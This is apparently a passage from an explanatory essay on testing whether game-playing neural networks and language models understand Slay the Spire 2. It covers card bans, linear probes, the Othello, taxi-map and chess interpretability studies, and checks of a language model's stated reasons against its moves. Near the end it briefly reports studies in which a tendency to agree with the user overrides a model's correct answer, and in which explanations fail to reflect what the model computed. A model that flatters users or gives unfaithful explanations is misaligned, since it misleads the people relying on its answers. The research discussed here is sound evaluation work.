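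The network may avoid a strategy because the strategy is worse, so avoidance doesn't show that the network fails to understand it. During the Defect's training, Chen and colleagues suspected that deck-building was holding the network back and tried five remedies, including a bias towards particular types of deck. None improved the win rate, and forcing a deck type lowered it by 6 to 12 percentage points. The drop could mean that those types are weaker than the decks the network prefers, or that they are just as good for a practised player but the network plays them poorly because it has seldom used them.

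Pick rates have a similar problem, because a greedy network always makes the same choice in the same position, while human pick rates average over thousands of people with different tastes. AlphaDefect's networks take most cards either almost always or almost never. The Ironclad network, for example, takes Stone Armor in 85% of offers, and players take it in 19%. Each player might be as predictable as the network, even though the averaged rates make the network look more rigid.

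### Taking away the favourite cards

Testers can force an agent out of its usual strategy by removing the cards it picks most often from the rewards and shops. They should remove a whole group, such as all the Silent's poison cards, since an agent that loses one card may replace it with a near-identical one. The removed cards should not be offered at all, because the agent's training never included cards that were shown but couldn't be taken.

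If the Silent network's win rate dropped from 71% to 45% when poison was banned, that alone wouldn't show a lack of understanding. Poison may be the character's best strategy. If so, relying on it in the ordinary game was good play, and an expert would also win less without it. Testers need to know how much the ban hurts an agent of similar strength that uses a wider range of strategies.

AlphaDefect has one, the second Silent network described earlier, which uses both poison and Shivs and wins about as often. If its win rate fell from 73% to 62% under the same ban, that would be a drop of 11 points, compared with 26 for the first network. The extra 15 points would measure how much more the first network depends on poison. With 1,000 seeds in each of the four conditions, the uncertainty would be about six points either way, so a difference of 15 would be clear. Banning Shivs would check the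 design, because it should barely change the first network's win rate and slightly lower the second's.

Training the network further under the ban would show how much of its knowledge carries over, as it would with a new character. Testers would have to give the second network the same extra training to know how much recovery to expect.

A ban still tests two skills at once, choosing replacement cards and playing them. Testers could use human runs to test the second skill alone. Chen and colleagues started from the final deck in each uploaded Silent run and undid the recorded changes floor by floor, which gave them 331,697 positions just before fights, from 25,711 runs. The researchers used these positions for training, but testers could use them to give the first Silent network a Shiv deck that it would never have built.

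Both Silent networks would then fight from the same Shiv positions and, for comparison, from the same poison positions, with new randomness each time. If the first network wins about as often as the second from both sets, it can play Shivs but tends not to draft them. If it matches the second network with poison but wins far less often with Shivs, the testers have found a real gap in its play, because the second network can win those Shiv positions without knowing the random outcomes in advance.

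## Looking inside the agent and at its stated reasons

The checks so far change the game, the input or the starting position and compare how the agent plays. Two agents could pass all of them and still choose their moves in very different ways. Philosophers disagree about whether that difference matters for understanding.

### Lookup tables and rules of thumb

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet only one might be intelligent, because they produce their behaviour differently. His example is a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would, but looks up each answer in a vast table that people prepared in advance.

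Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, describe a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards from a stored list of move sequences. They think it is unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. A similar program for *Slay the Spire 2* could look up the best move for every position in a table. It would play perfectly, but nothing in the table would correspond to the rule for poison.

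In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If he is right, a good enough test of behaviour could show whether a machine is intelligent.

A more practical reply is that nobody could build such a table for this game. With about two quadrillion seeds and 800 decisions per run, a table covering only the positions that one greedy network would reach, with one character at one difficulty, would need up to 1.6 quintillion entries. That is more than 80 billion entries for each of the 19.4 million parameters in AlphaDefect's Defect network, so the network must have learned something far more compact.

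The agent could still be using a large collection of rules of thumb, such as "block when the next attack would take a quarter of your HP" or "take poison cards in the first act". Thousands of these would fit in a network that size. Each could be wrong in some positions, but if those positions are rare or the mistakes do little harm, the collection could win most runs. As it covered more of the unusual positions, it would become harder to distinguish from knowledge of the rules. Researchers therefore look inside networks to see what they calculate and how closely the calculation matches the real rule.

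### Finding a fact in a network's activity

A network processes its input in layers, and its activity after each layer is a list of numbers, z. A linear probe is a formula, w·z + b, that predicts a fact about the game from z. To fit the probe, researchers run the network on thousands of positions without changing it, record z, and choose the weights w and the constant b that predict the fact best. Then they test the formula on new positions.

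A successful probe shows that the information is present in z, but the network may not have computed it. Li and colleagues therefore ask whether a formula as simple as the probe could get the same information directly from the input. AlphaDefect's input already contains each card's modified damage and the Silent's upcoming poison damage, so finding either in z would be little evidence that the network computed it.

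A better target would be whether the player can kill an enemy this turn with a combination of cards. The test hands have to vary, so that the answer depends on which cards the player has enough energy to play and whether one of them makes the enemy Vulnerable. If the most damage the player could deal were 17 in every test hand, the answer would depend only on the enemy's HP, which is in the input. As a control, researchers can fit the same kind of probe to a network with random weights. If the probe does just as well on that network, training didn't produce the information.

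Li and colleagues also exclude facts that a simple formula could compute from the network's output. If a network always attacks when it can kill, a probe for "can kill" may only be detecting the move it is about to make. Fights with two enemies avoid this problem when killing one of them is the wrong move.

Even if a fact passes these tests, the agent may not use it to decide, because later layers may not use the numbers that the probe relies on. To find out, researchers change the activity and let the network finish its calculation. They might shift z along the direction w until the probe's output changes from "can't kill" to "can kill". If the network uses this information to decide, it should now attack in positions where it previously blocked. A shift of the same size in a random direction should have much less effect, and so should the original shift in positions where a kill isn't relevant.

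### What the Othello studies found

The best-known test of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which players trap lines of the opponent's pieces and flip them. Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from the moves played so far. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network's predictions are legal more than 99% of the time.

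Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes that were themselves small neural networks had error rates as low as 1.7%. But a probe that powerful might have computed the state of the board itself, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

Neel Nanda and colleagues resolved this in 2023 with linear probes that predicted whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. The probes were more than 99% accurate from the fourth layer onwards, and changing the network's activity along their directions changed its predictions. The network had represented the board, but in terms that the first researchers hadn't expected. A probe of a card-playing network could fail for the same reason, for example if it were trained to predict the amount of poison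 on an enemy when the network represents how many turns the enemy has left.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. They consider this much stronger evidence than earlier work provided that such models learn the board's layout.

Other researchers studied how the network computes the board state and the legal moves, and found many small rules. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron from an earlier study that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's pieces. The condition doesn't depend on who owned the pieces on B4 and C4, so the neuron must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

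Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board explained more than 70% of the variation in activity. They then switched off the neurons linked to one pattern that makes a particular move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its previous value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made it legal, and in 0.8% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore behave roughly as their rules describe, but the network can usually reach the same answer without them.

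So a network can have a world model, meaning an internal representation of the game's state, and also rely on heuristics. Othello-GPT has a representation of the board that affects its choices, and it also relies heavily on small, partly unreliable rules. Small components can even implement the game's actual rules. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) finds local checkers in a Sudoku-trained network that test the puzzle's constraints.

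The representation may also be only as detailed as the task requires. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network that had learned to predict Othello moves and was then trained further to output the whole board. Often it recovered only enough of the board to determine the legal moves. By analogy, a network trained to win with the Silent might represent poison well enough to choose between its usual plays, but not well enough to handle a card that changes how poison works.

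*MetaOthello* examines a network that learned two sets of Othello rules. The network uses one representation of the board for both, plus a small separate feature that determines which rules apply when they conflict. We can learn little about that feature from the network's behaviour where the rules agree. Similarly, we can learn little from thousands of ordinary wins about how an agent would handle the doubled Vulnerable bonus.

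### When the map is right but the route is wrong

An agent's result on a behavioural test, good or bad, doesn't always show whether its internal model is right. In 2024, researchers trained a network on random taxi routes through Manhattan. It predicted legal turns 99% of the time, but the map they reconstructed from its outputs contained many impossible streets. They concluded that the network was very far from having learned the real street map.

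Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's internal activity and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from this activity, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. They also altered the activity so that it represented the taxi as next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn then reached the destination in at least one trial.

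The network makes illegal turns because it sometimes represents its position incorrectly. On long routes far from the destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens and signals for other intersections interfere with it. Strengthening the correct signal removed much of the tendency to make illegal turns. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, so many position errors don't immediately cause an illegal turn.

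An agent in *Slay the Spire 2* could fail in much the same way. It might represent poison correctly in ordinary fights but lose track of it and make a bad move on the twentieth turn of a boss fight with an unusually large deck. Testers who saw only that move would conclude that the agent had never learned the rule.

### Chess networks that find the right move and reject it

Researchers have also studied whether a chess network can plan ahead without a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) took the network that normally guides the search in the chess program Leela Chess Zero and had it choose moves alone. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't.

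For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position, for example by adding a piece. They then copied the network's activity for one square from the altered position into its calculation for the original. If this made the network less likely to play the right move, that square's activity had mattered to the decision. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activity in one of the later layers had, on average, an effect equivalent to lowering the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. The equivalent drop was to about 37% for the most important of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination. A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

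This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in the difficult puzzles it solves, but not that it does so in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep, counting both players' moves, but the behaviour varied greatly with the position.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined puzzles that the same network gets wrong and worked out which move it would have chosen if its calculation had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct solution but the final layer didn't. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. About 87% of them involved sacrificing a piece, and the late layers tended to replace the sacrifice with a safer move.

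The network also estimates each side's chance of winning. In 97% of these puzzles, it estimated a better chance for its own side after the correct move than after the move it chose. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same shift solved 519 more but failed 129 it had previously solved.

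A wrong move therefore doesn't prove that the agent calculated incorrectly. If researchers find a correct calculation inside the network, they still have to check that it determines the move.

### Switching the difficulty from A10 to A0

Chen and Xie ran the closest experiment on a deck-building agent. Their network scores the legal actions and estimates the chance of winning the run. They took 139,744 decisions with more than one legal action from the Ironclad network's own A10 runs. They then changed only the difficulty number in the input, from A10 to A0, and checked whether the network's greedy action changed. They also tested the Regent network. Both networks were versions from before the Ironclad's last round of A10 training.

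| | Ironclad | Regent |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning with the input at A10 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Estimated chance of winning with the input at A0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Greedy actions that changed | 5.9% | 3.4% |
| Greedy actions in shops that changed | 15.0% | 10.5% |

Chen and Xie conclude that difficulty affects the networks' estimates of their chances but hardly affects their choice of actions. They suggest this is because most of the training took place below A10. The Ironclad network may have learned a strategy that wins nine runs in ten at A0 and may use it almost unchanged at A10, where it wins one in eight. This resembles the chess puzzles in which the network rated another move higher than the one it played.

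But the same action may often be best at both levels. If an enemy is about to deal a fatal blow, the player has to block at A0 as well as at A10. The positions also came from A10 runs, so the input already included the enemies' stronger attacks. The difficulty number mainly adds information about later floors, which matters much more for predicting the result than for choosing the next card in a fight. It should matter more in shops, where the player prepares for those floors, and the networks' choices changed most there.

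A 5.9% change is not necessarily small, either. A winning A10 run takes about 750 decisions, so at that rate the Ironclad network would choose differently about 44 times per run.

To decide between the two readings, researchers need to know how often the best action differs between A0 and A10. They could start real A0 and A10 runs from the same shop with the same deck and HP, try each purchase many times, and compare how often the network goes on to win. If the best purchase differed in 15% of shops and the network changed its choice in those shops, it would be using the difficulty sensibly. If the best purchase differed in half of them, the network would be missing most of the adjustments it should make. Using real A0 runs would also avoid a flaw in the original experiment, whose input combined A10 enemies with an A0 label, which never happens in the real game.

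Chen and Xie changed an input, not the network's internal activity, so their result can't show where in the network the information about difficulty stops affecting the choice of action. Researchers could find out by copying activity from the A0 calculation into the A10 calculation, one layer at a time, as Jenner and colleagues did with chess positions.

Nobody seems to have published a probing study of a deck-building agent yet. Chen and Xie have released their code and the weights of their five networks, so other researchers could probe those networks.

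### Comparing a language model's reasons with its moves

Language models can explain their choices, which is especially useful when they never win, because a win rate of zero doesn't show whether a model misunderstands the cards or understands them but plans badly. *AgenticSTS* cites a public AGI-Eval benchmark that lists no A0 wins for any of five language-model configurations.

Testers can separate these cases by asking about synergies, meaning cards that work better together. With the Necrobinder, for example, they could ask whether a card that gives her companion Osty more HP also strengthens any of her attacks, which it does. If a model answers correctly but keeps refusing such cards during a run, it has the knowledge but isn't using it. The test should include about as many pairs of cards that don't help each other as pairs that do, because otherwise a model that always answers "yes"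 would score well. It should also use new or renamed cards, since a model may have read the answer in a guide.

A model's explanations during play are harder to judge. Chen and Xie published every action, stated reason and note from the 23 games that language models finished in their text interface. Anyone with the same version of the game can replay those 23 games to recover what the model was shown. An assessor can check whether the facts in each explanation are true and whether they support the chosen action. If a model says an attack will kill an enemy with 12 HP, the assessor can use the game to check how much damage the attack does.

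An explanation may be true and sensible but still not be the reason for the action. Suppose a model with 11 HP plays Defend and explains that the enemy is about to deal 12 damage. The tester can return to that position and change the enemy's intent so that it won't attack that turn. If the model still plays Defend and gives a new reason, the threat of death probably didn't determine its choice.

The tester can also change something the explanation leaves out, such as the order in which the interface lists the legal actions. If the model's choice then changes, the explanation is missing one of the causes of that choice. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester should also repeat the original prompt several times to see how often the choice changes when the prompt doesn't.

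Researchers who can examine a language model's internal activity have a more direct method. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writing rhyming couplets. Words that could end the second line were already active inside the model before it began that line, and they influenced what it wrote. If a model playing *Slay the Spire 2* turns down a card on floor 5 and writes that the card is too slow for the final boss, a researcher could look for signs of that boss in the model's activity at that moment.

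Language models, like the chess network, can lose a correct answer partway through their calculation. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which the right answer was detectable in a model's middle layers, but false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user overrode it. An explanation of the final answer could then fail to reflect what the model had computed earlier. Outdated advice about a boss, supplied by the agent's harness, might also override a correct answer.

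These internal methods require access to the model's weights. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-6 Astra's weights, so outside researchers can study it only through its answers and actions. Chen and Xie ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on their own hardware, which would let them examine its internal activity. But its runs ended so early that it would be a poor subject for studying how a language model plans for the final bosses.
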